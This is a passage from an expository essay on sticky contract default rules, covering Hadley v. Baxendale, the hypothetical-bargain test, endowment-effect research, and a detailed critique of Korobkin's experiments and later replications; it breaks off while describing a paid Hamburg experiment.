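# Sticky Default Terms and Defaults That Shape What People Want

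## Default terms and the assumption that they follow the parties' wishes

A default term (or default rule) governs part of a contract when the parties say nothing about it, but they are free to replace it with a term of their own. For example, two firms may agree on goods and a quantity without mentioning when or where the seller must deliver. If they later disagree about delivery, a court supplies the missing term from rules made by legislatures and earlier courts, which lawyers call gap-filling. The usual advice to those who write these rules is to supply the term the parties would have wanted. That advice assumes the parties would have wanted the same term under any other rule. *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules* (Korobkin, 1998) reported experiments in which law students' preferences changed with the default.

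### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects several reasons economists have proposed for gaps in contracts. People fail to foresee an event, or they foresee it and judge that writing a clause for it would cost more than it is worth. Sometimes a clause would be useless because no court could verify at reasonable cost whether the event had happened. Parties also leave points open on purpose, planning to renegotiate or let a judge decide once everyone knows more. And one side may keep quiet because raising the subject would reveal information it wants to keep private. Even a contract that looks complete usually has gaps. In the paper's example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 does not cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

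Some rule has to settle what happens when a contract has a gap. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, points out that a legal system could refuse to enforce any such contract, but that this refusal would itself be a default, with "no obligation" as its content. Lawmakers can therefore choose which defaults to have, but not whether to have any.

Defaults differ from mandatory rules, which the parties cannot replace. The ban on fraud in negotiations is mandatory because a party planning fraud could otherwise use the contract to exclude it. Lawmakers use mandatory rules to protect outsiders, or one party from the other. Korobkin argues that when lawmakers enact a default, they have in effect decided that the parties' wishes take precedence over other policy concerns. Schwartz and Scott (2016) likewise describe this part of contract law as residual, since people are free to make their own deals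 and the law specifies only what they leave out.

### The miller and the carrier

The standard example in this literature is an English case about the City Flour Mills in Gloucester, whose history Conway-Jones (2016) tells in *How a Gloucester Flour Mill Made Legal History*. In May 1853 the crank shaft of a steam engine at the mill broke. The owners, Joseph and Jonah Hadley, had to send the shaft to the engine's makers at Greenwich as a pattern for a new one. They paid £2 4s. to the carriers Pickford & Co., whose senior partner was Joseph Baxendale. Through some neglect the shaft arrived late, the mill stood idle for several extra days, and the Hadleys sued for lost profits.

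In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial because the trial judge should have told the jury not to count the profits the Hadleys' mill lost when its shaft was late. Under the court's rule, a party that breaks a contract owes compensation for losses that follow from the breach in the usual course of things, and for losses that both sides could reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract. Most millers who send off a shaft do not lose profits if it is late, since they might, for instance, have a spare. The case report records that the Hadleys' servant told the carrier's clerk that the mill had stopped, but the court reasoned as if the carrier had known only that the shaft was broken and that its customers were millers.

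A remark in the judgment shows that the rule is a default. Baron Alderson observed that if the carrier had known of the special circumstances, the parties might have "specially provided for the breach of contract by special terms". So the Hadleys could have bargained for full liability, under which the carrier pays for every loss the delay causes, foreseeable or not. They did not, and the court held them to limited liability. According to Korobkin, the highest courts of 43 American states have cited the decision with approval.

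### What the parties would have agreed

The dominant view is that a court or legislature should choose between limited and full liability by using the hypothetical-bargain test, which fills the gap with the term the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained over it without cost. In a 1991 opinion, Judge Richard Posner wrote that contract law should give the parties "what they would have stipulated for expressly" if they had known the future and paid nothing to negotiate.

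The test is based on the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase. The theorem holds that if bargaining is easy enough, people will reach the efficient arrangement (the one with the largest joint gain) whatever the initial legal rule. An invented example shows how this works for the shaft.

Suppose a delay would cost one particular miller £50 in profits that the carrier could not foresee, and that one shipment in a hundred is late. The miller's expected loss is 10 shillings a shipment, at 20 shillings to the pound. If the carrier had to bear that loss, it would spend 4 shillings a shipment on extra care, which would cut the chance of delay to 1 in 500 and leave it with an expected payout of 2 shillings. Full liability would therefore be worth 10 shillings a shipment to the miller and cost the carrier 6.

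If limited liability is the default, the miller will pay up to 10 shillings for full liability. This is the miller's willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give to gain a term. The carrier will accept anything above 6, so they settle on, say, 8 shillings on top of the freight charge and write full liability into the contract. If full liability is the default, the carrier would pay up to 6 shillings to escape it, but the miller's willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take to give a term up, is 10. They cannot agree on a price, so full liability stays. The default may affect how much money each party ends up with, but the term is the same either way.

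All this depends on bargaining costing nothing. If haggling and drafting cost 5 shillings, the pair will keep the limited-liability default, because switching to full liability would gain them only 4. They would have had that gain without bargaining if the law had made full liability the default. Craswell sets out the two versions of this argument. If contracting is prohibitively expensive, people will be stuck with whatever default they get, so it should be the efficient one. If contracting is costly but not prohibitively so, a default that matches their wishes saves them the expense.

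The test cannot identify a most efficient term for something like the price, because every price divides the same joint gain and none enlarges it. *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) explores filling such gaps according to the parties' relative bargaining power. The test is easier to apply to liability terms, because they change how much care people take and so change the size of the gain.

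### Two theories that share an assumption

A single default has to serve many different shippers. A majoritarian default is the term most parties would choose, so that as few as possible need to bargain their way out. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, who named this approach in a 1989 article, added a second kind, the penalty default, which is set against a party's interest so that the party must reveal information. They argued that the *Hadley* rule can work this way. A miller with unusually large losses may prefer to hide them, since a carrier with market power would raise its price if it knew. Limited liability leaves such a miller unprotected until he asks for more coverage, and the carrier learns from his request that the shipment needs extra care.

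If the problem is instead that carriers know the law and shippers do not, the same reasoning supports full liability as the default, because a carrier that wants less exposure must then raise the matter, which informs the shipper. The two camps can disagree about almost any rule, but both assume that what the parties want does not depend on which term is the default. Neither had tested this assumption, which Korobkin named the preference-exogeneity assumption. In Korobkin's illustration, some buyers prefer delivery on Tuesdays and others on Wednesdays, and making Tuesday the legal default will not make the Wednesday buyers prefer Tuesday.

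The assumption comes from rational-choice theory, on which the economic analysis of law rests. A rational shipper compares how much he expects to lose if the carrier bears the risk with how much he expects to lose if he bears it himself. Neither figure depends on which term is the default. His WTP and WTA for full liability should therefore be equal, as they were in the example, apart from the small effect of being slightly richer if he starts with the better term.

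Suppose instead that the value a miller places on full liability depends on the default term, and that full liability costs the carrier 12 shillings. A miller who starts with full liability comes to value it at 14 shillings, while one who starts without it would still pay only 10.

| Default | Miller's value for full liability | Carrier's cost of full liability | Term after free bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
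| Limited liability | 10s. (WTP) | 12s. | Limited liability |
| Full liability | 14s. (WTA) | 12s. | Full liability |

The parties keep whichever default they start with, even though bargaining is still free and neither is hiding information. This happens whenever the carrier's cost lies between the miller's willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA). It happens over a wider range if the carrier also grows attached to whichever term favours it, and so demands more to take on liability than it would pay to be rid of it.

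If a default shapes what the parties want, the hypothetical-bargain test has two correct answers, one for each default they could have started from. For a lawmaker who wants to follow the majority, what most parties prefer may depend on the rule the lawmaker chooses. Penalty defaults can also become less effective, because they work only if the disadvantaged party wants to contract out of them, and that wish weakens if a term becomes more attractive by being the default.

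### Mugs, tokens and inherited portfolios

When Korobkin wrote, psychologists and economists already had much evidence that the value people place on something depends on their starting point. Three terms recur in this research. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one has it or believes one is entitled to it. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer the current state of affairs because it is current. Loss aversion, which is often used to explain both, is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

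In the best-known demonstration, *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) ran markets with 44 Cornell students. In the first three rounds the students traded tokens, each with a cash value fixed in advance for its holder. Theory predicted 11 trades a round, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. Then every second student received a coffee mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. Because the mugs were assigned by chance, about half of the 22 should have gone to students who valued them less than some of those without one, so theory again predicted 11 trades. Over four rounds the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner wanted $5.25 to sell, while the median buyer would pay $2.25 to $2.75. The trading rules were the same as in the token rounds, so neither confusion nor transaction costs explain the gap.

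*The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes a follow-up experiment that included "choosers" as well as sellers and buyers. Choosers did not own a mug and picked between a mug and a sum of money at each price. Sellers faced the same choice, except that they already owned the mug. The median price was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers, so most of the gap between sellers and buyers came from sellers' reluctance to give up the mug.

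It is less clear whether owners wanted the mug more. In another study that Kahneman and colleagues report, 56% of students who had received a pen kept it when offered two chocolate bars instead, while only 24% of the other students chose the pen. Yet the pen owners had not rated pens as more attractive than the others had. Ownership seems mainly to have made giving up the pen more painful. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, dispute that such reluctance to trade shows loss aversion or an endowment effect.

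A default is less like a mug than like an option that happens to be in place already, and for that the closer precedent is Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave 486 students a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. One concerned an inheritance to invest in one of four ways. Some students read that they had inherited cash; others read that most of the money already sat in one of the four investments and that switching would cost next to nothing. Municipal bonds attracted 32% of students in the neutral version, 47% when the bonds were the existing investment, and 21% when something else was. Pooling all their questions, the two economists fitted a simple pair of equations. If a share *N* of people choose an option in the neutral version, then

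- about 0.17 + 0.83*N* choose it when it is the status quo;
- about 0.83*N* choose it when another option is.

An option that would get half the votes in a two-way choice thus gets roughly 59% when it is the status quo. The advantage is largest for options that few people would otherwise pick. However, nobody in these experiments received any money, and some groups were small (the 47% is 9 students out of 19).

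### Why contracts might be different

Korobkin gives a good reason to doubt that this applies to default terms. The student with a mug can take it home whatever anyone else does, but a carrier that benefits from the *Hadley* rule has nothing until a shipper signs, and the shipper can refuse to sign unless the carrier gives up the rule. Until then the carrier holds at most what Korobkin calls an "illusory" endowment. Any benefit from the term is part of the gain the two sides create by making a deal, and how they divide that gain should depend on their bargaining strength. On this view, sensible negotiators would not treat the default as already theirs and would feel no loss in trading it away.

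A second reason comes from the psychologists' own work. Kahneman and colleagues expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell, and they found none in their token markets. They later added that a seller in ordinary commerce does not experience the sale of stock as a loss. A shipping company that prices liability clauses every day may see them much as the students saw the tokens, as things to trade.

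Before 1998 there was also one experiment directly on contracts, and its result pointed the same way. The law professor Stewart Schwab had students negotiate a labour agreement that covered, among other issues, whether management could move work to non-union plants. When the default allowed relocation, 57.4% of the pairs agreed to permit it, compared with 51.9% when the default forbade it. The difference was not statistically significant. But Schwab had told each negotiator exactly how many points the clause was worth, which made it rather like a token, so the default could do little to change how they valued it. People negotiating real liability clauses aren't given such values. The Hadleys could not have known what a late shaft would cost them or how likely the delay was. Under that kind of uncertainty, a default might influence what people think a term is worth.

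The illusory-endowment argument also proves less than it seems to, because it shows only that a default is not property. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students owned nothing either, yet a sentence describing one option as already in place was enough to change their choices. A default's effect depends on whether negotiators see it as the status quo, which takes an experiment to find out because it cannot be worked out from the legal nature of a default.

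The question also arises outside contract law, because people give incomplete instructions to machines. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal economist, compared such instructions to incomplete contracts in 2018. In their example, designers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room but never think about vases. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, because law and custom add an implied term to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some similar way to use outside norms to fill the gaps in what people ask for. A system that fills gaps by guessing its user's wishes applies something close to the hypothetical-bargain test, and it likewise assumes that those wishes do not depend on the guess.

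## How to test whether a default changes what people want

Counting how many contracts keep a default does not test this assumption. Parties may keep a term because they like it, because changing it would cost too much, or because they never knew it was there. The terms people write for themselves are a poor guide too. As Korobkin points out, the parties who bother to write a term are mostly those whom the default suits badly. An experiment avoids both problems by giving similar people the same deal under different defaults. It takes four steps:

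1. Hold the deal fixed. Everyone reads about the same parties, the same risks and the same estimates of cost.
2. Vary only the default. Half the people learn that the law supplies one term if the contract is silent, and the other half learn that it supplies the opposite term. Both halves learn that the parties can agree on something else.
3. Ask for a valuation. People who start with the favourable term state their willingness to accept (WTA), and people who start without it state their willingness to pay (WTP).
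4. Add a neutral version, in which neither term is the default.

If defaults have no influence on preferences, the two average valuations should be about equal. If the averages differ, the neutral version helps show which default changed people's valuations, and by how much. The experimenter has to assign the versions at random so that other differences between people even out. In a survey of experiments in law and economics, McAdams (1998) calls random assignment the essence of a true experiment.

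### Union negotiators with fixed points

In *A Coasean Experiment on Contract Presumptions*, Schwab (1988) varied the default but did not ask for a valuation. Students bargained in pairs, one acting for the union and one for management, over the hourly wage, vacation days, noise reduction and the clause on moving work to non-union plants. McAdams reports that the results counted towards the students' course grades. Each negotiator had a private sheet listing how many points each outcome was worth, and could talk about it but not show it.

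In half the pairs, a ban on moving work was worth 300 points to the union, while avoiding the ban was worth 200 to management. In the other half, management had more to gain. Schwab told some pairs of each kind that management could move work unless the contract forbade it, and told the others that management could not move work unless the contract allowed it.

Pairs agreed to let management move work in 57.4% of contracts when the default allowed it and in 51.9% when it did not. These rates fit 31 out of 54 contracts and 28 out of 54. A difference of three contracts could easily be chance. But with groups this small, the result is also consistent with a true effect of more than 20 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that defaults make no difference.

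Union negotiators won better contracts overall when the default favoured them, and management did worse. Schwab wrote that negotiators acted "as if they must purchase the right" when the default favoured the other side. This counts against the argument that a default gives nobody anything until the other side signs, because the students seem to have treated it as something they could trade. Because the point sheets fixed the clause's value, the experiment could not show whether the default also made them want the clause more.

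### The price of limited liability

Korobkin did ask for valuations in his experiments. The participants were 151 University of Illinois law students near the end of their first year, all of whom had taken a contracts course. They were unpaid and spent about fifteen minutes on a questionnaire. Each played a lawyer for NextDay, an overnight carrier negotiating to deliver packages for a catalogue company, Gifts, Inc. NextDay's managers would almost certainly follow the lawyer's advice. At the end of the year, they would decide, based on how the contract had turned out, whether to use the lawyer again.

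The students considered several issues from this negotiation and saw only one default for each. Korobkin told them to rely only on the law as the questionnaire described it, and later asked whether that description matched what they had learned in class. The answers of those who said it did not match did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

One scenario was modelled on *Hadley v. Baxendale*. Gifts, Inc. would be sending packages of varying value and urgency through NextDay, and a late delivery could be very costly even if nobody could tell from looking at the package. Some students read that the law made NextDay liable only for foreseeable losses. Gifts, Inc. had proposed full liability and was willing to pay a higher fee for it. These students recommended the smallest extra charge per package that NextDay should accept, from $1 to $10, or advised it to refuse at any price.

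Other students read that the law made NextDay liable for all losses and that NextDay wanted to limit its liability. They recommended the largest discount per package that NextDay should offer in return, again from $1 to $10, or advised it to offer none. All the students read the same estimate from NextDay's accountants, who were more than 95% sure that full liability would cost the company between $0 and $10 a package but could not say where in that range the cost would fall.

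The 26 students who started with limited liability would give it up for $6.96 on average, while the 28 who started with full liability would pay an average of $4.46 for limited liability. If the default had no influence, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Three of the 26 refused to give up limited liability at any price, and Korobkin counted their answers as $10. Without those three, the average is $6.57, still significantly higher than $4.46.

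Another scenario concerned what NextDay owed when delivery became impossible or commercially unreasonable, for example because of an unforeseen event beyond its control. Under one default, NextDay was excused and had to refund only the delivery fee, while under the other it still owed damages. The students priced the excuse as a lump sum for the year. They had no estimate of its value and knew only that the contract would bring in about $2 million a year, about 20% of it profit.

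Those who started with the excuse wanted an average of $302,000 to give it up, about three-quarters of a year's profit on the contract, while those who started without it would pay an average of $78,000 to get it, about a fifth of a year's profit. A few very high answers raised the larger average, but the difference was still highly significant when Korobkin removed answers above $400,000, and also when he compared logarithms of the answers to reduce the influence of extreme values.

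### How many deals the gap would prevent

A few extreme answers can produce a gap between averages, so the gap does not measure how many contracts would end up with a different term. Korobkin therefore simulated negotiations over liability, pairing each student with a series of imaginary lawyers for Gifts, Inc. He took the lawyers' valuations from the students' answers.

If limited liability is the default, matching each of NextDay's 26 minimum prices with each of Gifts, Inc.'s 28 maximum prices makes 728 pairs. If full liability is the default, NextDay is the buyer and Gifts, Inc. the seller, and the same two sets of answers make another 728 pairs. A pair trades, which changes the default, if the buyer's maximum is at least the seller's minimum. If the default had no effect on valuations, both sets of answers would follow the same pattern and about half of the 1,456 pairs should trade.

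Korobkin published the full distribution of answers, so anyone can redo the count. The table shows the count for one set of 728 pairs. For example, seven students would accept $5, and 15 students on the other side would pay $5 or more, which gives 105 trades.

| Seller's minimum | Sellers | Buyers who would pay that or more | Trades if ties count | Buyers who would pay more | Trades if ties do not count |
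|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 22 | 22 |
| $3 | 1 | 22 | 22 | 19 | 19 |
| $4 | 2 | 19 | 38 | 15 | 30 |
| $5 | 7 | 15 | 105 | 7 | 49 |
| $6 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| $7 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| $8 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| $9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | | 216 | | 132 |

Doubling the totals to cover both defaults gives 432 trades (30% of all pairs) if ties count and 264 (18%) if they do not. Korobkin reports the higher figure and compares it with the expected 50%. Whether ties count matters because the students answered in whole dollars and many of them chose $5, the middle of the accountants' range.

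Neither count quite fits the 50% benchmark, which assumes that half of the ties count as trades. If both sides' answers followed the same pattern, buyers would offer more than sellers asked as often as they offered less, and the remaining pairs would tie. Counting half of the ties here gives 348 trades, or 24% of pairs. On that count, the default prevents slightly more than half of the expected changes, rather than the 40% that Korobkin calculated.

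In the simulation for the impossibility excuse, 242 of 1,100 pairs (22%) trade, again counting ties as trades. The other 78% would keep whichever rule they started with, even though bargaining costs them nothing.

These percentages depend on the simulation's assumption that lawyers for Gifts, Inc., a role no student played, are as attached to the default as NextDay's lawyers. If a large customer's lawyers were less attached to it, more of the deals would go through.

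### A neutral version that was not quite neutral

Liability clauses plainly favour one side, so the default could only change how strongly the students wanted them. To test whether a default can also change which term people want, Korobkin asked who should pay the lawyers if NextDay and Gifts, Inc. sued each other. The options were that each company would pay its own or that the loser would pay for both. Either rule might help NextDay. Making the loser pay might reduce weak lawsuits against the company, but it might also make disputes harder to settle when both sides expect to win. The questionnaire gave arguments like these for and against each rule, and neither company would pay the other for the choice.

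Only this scenario had a neutral version, in which students read that the contract had to include one of the two rules and picked one.

| Default | Students | Favoured "loser pays" |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own | 17 | 41% |
| Loser pays | 18 | 72% |
| None | 17 | 35% |

A majority in each of the first two groups preferred the rule they already had. Korobkin found that their answers together differed significantly from what the neutral version would predict. But that test treats the neutral group's 35% as exact, although it comes from only 6 of 17 students and could easily have been a few points higher or lower. In a direct comparison of the two groups that had a default (7 of 17 against 13 of 18), chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for significance.

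The neutral group may also not have been neutral. Support for having each side pay its own lawyers was no higher when that rule was the default (59%) than in the neutral version (65%). Korobkin's explanation is that every American law student knows that each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the neutral group probably saw this as the status quo without being told.

That is plausible, and it makes the evidence for a default effect somewhat stronger. If the neutral group had the same default in mind as the students who read about the American rule, the two groups can be combined. Then 13 of 34 students favoured "loser pays" when it was not the default, and 13 of 18 did when it was. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. However, this grouping became attractive only after the results were in. It also leaves the experiment without a neutral group, so nobody can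 tell what the students would have chosen with no default in mind. Anyone repeating the test should pick a term for which the participants know of no existing rule.

The test of the liability clause could also have had a neutral version. Like the choosers in the mug experiment, a third group of students could have chosen at each price between a contract with limited liability and one with full liability and a higher fee.

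Without such a group, the only point of comparison is $5, the midpoint of the accountants' estimate. Students who started with limited liability asked for about $2 more than that, and students who started without it offered about 50 cents less. As with the mugs, most of the gap is on the seller's side. But $5 is only the middle of a range, and a cautious lawyer with no default in mind might pay more than that to avoid an uncertain liability.

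### Ruling out other explanations

A gap between the two groups does not by itself show that preferences changed. Korobkin designed the questionnaire to exclude several other explanations.

The simplest alternative explanation is transaction costs, but the companies in these scenarios were already negotiating, and the students only had to name a price or pick a rule. Recommending a change took no more work than recommending the default. No one had to search for alternatives, because each scenario had only two possible terms.

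A customer's offer to pay for full liability can also signal that its packages are unusually risky. Korobkin guarded against this by leaving out how much Gifts, Inc. was willing to pay. The students learned only that it would like more protection, as any customer would. In the fees scenario, they learned nothing about what Gifts, Inc. wanted.

The versions did differ in who proposed the change. Gifts, Inc. proposed it when the default favoured NextDay, and NextDay proposed it when the default favoured Gifts, Inc. Some students might have raised their price out of spite, to stop an opponent from getting its way. Korobkin asked all the students whether they felt positive, negative or neutral about Gifts, Inc., and their answers had no significant effect on the prices they named.

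Wealth can also create a gap, because it limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. A poor person might ask a fortune for a family ring but be unable to offer much to buy it back. NextDay, however, was a large company, and this contract was a small part of its business. In the liability scenario it would not even need cash, since it would pay by charging less for later deliveries. Korobkin adds that the fees scenario involved no payment and still showed an effect. That is a good argument in principle, but the fees scenario had the smallest groups and the least certain result.

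Attitudes to risk do not explain the gap either, because they move both figures in the same direction. A cautious lawyer would want more money to take on full liability, but would also pay more to be rid of it.

People may also misstate their valuations. Buyers are used to starting low and sellers to starting high, which would produce a gap even if both valued the term equally. Korobkin told students to name their real limit, since they would try to negotiate something better. In the impossibility scenario, he also asked for their opening offer or demand to check that they understood the difference. Only four of the 151 gave an opening figure inconsistent with their limit, and he dropped their answers. This check shows that the students understood the question, but bargaining habits may still have affected the limits they gave.

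The wording of the law may also have influenced the students' advice. In the liability scenario, students who started with limited liability read that it was "the traditional legal rule", while the version with full liability did not include that phrase. A student might reasonably assume that a traditional rule is sensible and advise NextDay to keep it. Korobkin distinguishes his theory from the idea that people come to value a term because the law has endorsed it, but these questionnaires cannot separate the two. A cleaner test would describe both defaults in the same words and perhaps say that lawmakers had chosen between them arbitrarily.

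### Fear of regret

Loss aversion fits all of these results, since giving up a favourable clause can feel like a loss. But Korobkin finds this explanation unsatisfying because it does not account for why losses weigh more than gains. He suggests that people want to avoid regret, and that they expect to regret a bad outcome more if they caused it by acting than if they left things alone.

Suppose a lawyer advises NextDay to accept full liability for $5 a package, and claims then come to $8. The lawyer will feel responsible, because replacing the default was an action that gave up a safe position. If the lawyer had refused the $5 and claims would have come to only $2, NextDay would have missed a profit of $3 a package, but that mistake is less visible and probably easier to live with. The lawyer therefore asks for more than $5 to make up for the risk of regret. If NextDay starts with full liability,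 the lawyer would instead regret paying for a limit that turns out to be unnecessary, and so offers less than $5.

Some evidence supports the assumption about action and inaction. Korobkin cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about two investors. Mr. Paul owns shares in one company, considers switching to a second and decides against it. Mr. George owns shares in the second company and switches out of them. Both learn that they would have been $1,200 richer with the second company's shares. Although the two men lost the same amount, 92% of participants thought Mr. George would feel more regret.

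Regret could also explain why Schwab found no significant effect. Because the points were fixed in advance, a union negotiator who traded a clause worth 200 for concessions worth 300 could not later discover that the trade was a mistake. Korobkin's students, however, could not know what full liability would cost, so any advice they gave might turn out badly.

An experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, which Korobkin also describes, supports this reading. They gave people a pen and offered a small payment to swap it for an identical one, and more than 90% agreed. When they made a similar offer to people holding a lottery ticket, more than half refused to swap it for another ticket with the same chance of winning. The tickets were worth the same before the draw, but someone who had swapped away the winning ticket would have good reason to regret it.

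Korobkin's figures are also roughly consistent with this. When students had a range for the cost of liability, those with the favourable default asked for about 1.6 times what the others would pay. When they had no estimate, in the impossibility scenario, they asked for almost four times as much, so the gap was larger where uncertainty was greater. However, students chose from fixed answers that stopped at $10 in the liability scenario but could write any amount in the impossibility scenario, and that difference alone could account for much of the contrast.

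The explanation for Schwab's result came after the fact, and the two studies differed in many ways besides certainty. His students negotiated face to face over four issues and reached agreements, while Korobkin's worked alone and named prices. A proper test would vary only the default and how much people know about the outcome. If regret is the cause, the default's effect should shrink as the outcome becomes more certain. The same reasoning suggests that defaults matter most for clauses about rare events, whose value is hardest to estimate, and little when one term is clearly better.

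The questionnaire may also have encouraged regret. Each student knew that NextDay would review the contract after a year and might stop using a lawyer whose advice had gone wrong. An employee or outside lawyer can often defend keeping the standard term more easily than bargaining it away. The high prices may therefore partly reflect the students' own wish to avoid blame rather than what limited liability was worth to NextDay. Real companies rely on lawyers in this position, so the same wish could affect their contracts too. But someone who asked the lawyer what the company wants would get a misleading answer.

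### What a classroom questionnaire can establish

Korobkin based advice to lawmakers on these results, so it matters how well they carry over to real contracts. The students gave hypothetical answers and had nothing to gain or lose if their advice was bad. McAdams notes that psychologists tend to ask people questions, while economists pay them according to what they do, and that the two methods often produce different results. In *Testing the Endowment Effect for Default Rules* (2014), Marcin and Nicklisch criticize the 1998 study on similar grounds and report an experiment with payment and practice rounds.

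Korobkin replies that no answer took more effort than another or made a student look better. He also argues that comparing the groups protects against careless answers. If students generally name prices that are too high, both averages rise and the gap between them stays about the same.

This is right for errors that affect both groups equally, but a habit of buying low and selling high would push the two averages apart. The fees scenario avoids that problem because it involves no prices, but its evidence is statistically the weakest because each group had only 17 or 18 students.

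Using students may matter less. They are similar in education and ability to the lawyers they were playing, and differ mainly in experience. Korobkin doubts that experience would cure the bias, because people learn from experience only when they get clear feedback. A lawyer may find out that a clause cost the client money, but this does not show that the advice was wrong at the time. Still, this is an argument rather than a finding, and it applies least well to a carrier that signs thousands of similar contracts and can calculate what each clause costs on average.

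Korobkin also responds to economists who might expect competition to weed out companies that keep inefficient terms. He argues that companies act through individuals, and that clauses about unlikely events rarely cost enough to decide whether a business survives. By the same reasoning, the effect should be strongest where the two terms are close in value. NextDay's lawyers might keep a default that costs their client 50 cents a package but negotiate to replace one that costs $20.

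Each scenario had between three and six versions, and Korobkin also does not report the results for all of them. The liability results come from 54 of the 151 students, and readers cannot check whether the other versions showed the same pattern. The reported price differences are probably too large to be due to chance, but anyone repeating the study should publish the results for every version.

Finally, each student gave one answer under one default. Korobkin did not then tell those who had asked for $6.96 that the law no longer supplied limited liability and ask them again what it was worth. Their valuation might have fallen at once to what the other group offered, or it might have stayed high. A second question would show whether the default had given them a lasting preference for the term or had only made them reluctant to give it up while they had it.

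## Repeating the test with real money, bargaining partners and agents

Korobkin's students priced clauses for an imaginary company, earned nothing for careful answers and never met the other side. Later experiments have fixed these weaknesses, though no single experiment has fixed all of them. They consistently find that a default affects which term people end up with, but their results differ on whether this happens because the default changes what people want.

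### Two extra weeks of vacation

A lawyer who prices a clause for a client may be trying to avoid blame, but people who value a term for themselves don't have that motive. *Switching the Default Rule* (2002), by the law professor Cass Sunstein, reports a survey of this kind. About 150 law students imagined that they had accepted a job at a law firm for $120,000 a year. Half read that state law guaranteed two weeks of vacation and that the firm would add two more in return for a lower salary, and they stated the most salary they would give up. The other half read that state law gave them the extra two weeks unless they waived them, and they stated the least extra salary they would accept for waiving them.

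The median willingness to pay (WTP) was $6,000 and the median willingness to accept (WTA) was $13,000. Two weeks' pay at that salary is about $4,600, so buyers offered somewhat more than that pay, while sellers asked for nearly three times that pay. About four first-year students refused to sell at any price. Sunstein left them out and notes that the true gap is therefore larger, although four people in a group of 75 would move the median by only about two places.

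The question was realistic, since students choosing a first job do weigh salary against time off. But it was still hypothetical, and the two versions differed in more than the default. In the second version, workers could give up the extra weeks only through "explicit, noncoerced agreements". A student might infer from this wording that lawmakers thought the time important, or that most lawyers took it. Sunstein accepts that a default can convey such information, and believes that in some settings this explains what researchers describe as an endowment effect.

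### Whether people misunderstand the question

People in an experiment may bargain out of habit even when the rules make bargaining pointless. The economist Charles Plott and the law professor Kathryn Zeiler suspected that such misunderstandings, rather than attachment to what people own, might explain the gap between WTA and WTP. In *The Willingness to Pay-Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect"*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had taken against them: anonymous answers, a payment rule that rewards honest prices, and training and paid practice with that rule. With all of these in place, they found no gap for mugs, the good that Kahneman and colleagues had made famous.

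A liability clause is more like a lottery ticket than a mug, because its value depends on whether something goes wrong. Plott and Zeiler's participants practised on 14 rounds of lotteries before pricing the mugs, and there was a gap in those rounds. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that Plott and Zeiler had not published these data in their 2005 article, and reran both parts. Like Plott and Zeiler, they found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs.

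Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied to an earlier draft of that criticism in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*. They conceded that their abstract should have described the lotteries as training tools, but wrote that they had never claimed their procedure would remove every gap. They also gave reasons to distrust the lottery prices. Participants had priced the lotteries without any earlier practice, and many named prices that made no sense given what the lottery could pay. Sellers and buyers also seemed to hold different beliefs about how the same lottery would turn out, in which case they were not pricing the same thing.

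That last point is a fair objection to using lotteries as evidence of loss aversion, but it offers less comfort to someone who has to set a default, because people who negotiate a liability clause get no training in pricing it either. If having the clause makes them think a delay is more likely, the default still raises the price at which they will give it up, by changing their beliefs rather than their tastes.

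The result for mugs is also in doubt, since Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) reported a failed replication in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, examined repeated markets, where the prices people see may shape what they say a good is worth. A gap that shrinks with repetition might therefore reflect the influence of those prices, not just a reduction in confusion through practice.

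### A liability clause as a bet

At the University of Hamburg in September 2012, Marcin and Nicklisch tested a version of the *Hadley* rule on 107 students, who were paid according to their decisions. In the experiment, a company ships a good with a deliverer, and there is a 50% chance that it arrives late. If the deliverer is liable, the company receives the same amount either way, while the deliverer's payment depends on whether the good is late. If the deliverer is not liable, their positions are reversed. The default therefore gives the player it favors a certain payment and leaves the other with a risky one.

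In one round, for example, the sure payment was 10 units and the bet paid either 10 or 5, with four units worth one euro. After three practice rounds, the students played 14 more, using seven sets of payoffs. Each set appeared once under each default, so every student gave both a WTA and a WTP for the same change of rule, whereas Korobkin's students had given only one of the two.

Ninety of the students traded with each other. The player with the sure payment named the lowest price they would accept to swap positions, and the player with the bet named the highest price they would pay. If the offer was at least as high as the asking price, they swapped at the asking price.

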